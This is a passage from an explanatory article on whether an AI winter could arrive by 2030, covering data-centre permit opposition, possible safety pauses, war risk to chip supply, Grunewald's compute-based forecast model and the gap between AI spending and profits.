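Opposition to data centres is the most immediate of these causes. A company that cannot get a permit cannot use its chips, however good they are. For example, officials repeatedly rejected permits for the gas pipeline that was to supply power to Oracle's large project in New Mexico. Local bans tend to move construction elsewhere, but a national limit would be harder to avoid.

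Governments or developers might also deliberately slow AI progress for safety reasons. If they paused the training of stronger models, companies would keep selling the models they already had, and funding could survive for some time. A strict ban lasting many years would threaten funding more, since much of today's investment is a bet on better products.

Grunewald mentions a spectacular accident, a severe recession and a war between great powers as other possible causes. A war over Taiwan, where TSMC is based, would directly disrupt the supply of chips and could do more damage in a few months than the slowdown of Moore's law has done in a decade.

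### What forecasters expect

Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically between now and 2030. They give shortages of data and energy as examples of what might slow it. Chip efficiency affects the energy constraint, since less efficient chips need more electricity for the same work. Whether a slowdown led to an AI winter would depend on how much customers would still pay for models that had stopped improving.

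Grunewald put the chance of a winter by 2030 at only 5 per cent. He was answering William Eden, who had predicted one because he thought AI was unreliable, would earn little, and would run short of computing power. Eden thought the world's computing power would probably grow no more than another hundredfold. At a rate of 2.5-fold a year since March 2023, it has grown about 30-fold and would pass Eden's limit in the spring of 2028.

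Grunewald thought that Moore's law might last for decades, and that other improvements and higher spending could make up for its end. He tested this with a simple model of when developers could afford 10³⁵ operations, measured by the efficiency of 2022's methods. He guessed that this might be enough for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The model assumes that:

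- price-performance doubles every 1.5 to 3.1 years until 2030, and half as fast after that because Moore's law fails;
- the compute needed for a given result halves every 6 to 38 months;
- spending on a training run doubles every 6 to 10 months until it reaches $10 billion.

The result was a 50 per cent chance of such AI by 2040 and 80 per cent by 2045. In this model the end of Moore's law delays progress but does not stop it. The conclusion depends heavily on the guess of 10³⁵ operations and on how fast methods improve, which by 2023 researchers had measured well only for image recognition.

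Grunewald expected a new AI winter, if one came, to have one of three causes: larger models would stop bringing improvements, models would keep failing in situations unlike their training data, or developers would run out of good data. He blamed the earlier winters mainly on results that fell far short of expectations. He thought investors were mostly betting on ordinary products that speed up work, so they could be satisfied even if transformative AI never arrived.

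He was right about demand but too optimistic about profits. He expected systems such as ChatGPT to be profitable within one or two years, yet OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in a single quarter of 2026. (A model can earn more than it costs to run while its developer loses money on the next one, so the forecast may be true of particular models.)

His 5 per cent estimate also predates most of the boom. The cloud companies' capital spending has grown fivefold since 2023, and much more of it now depends on debt. So a fall by half within a year or two, which would meet his definition, looks considerably more likely than he thought. A long winter like the one in the late 1980s looks less likely while more than a billion people use AI and businesses pay over $100 billion a year for it.
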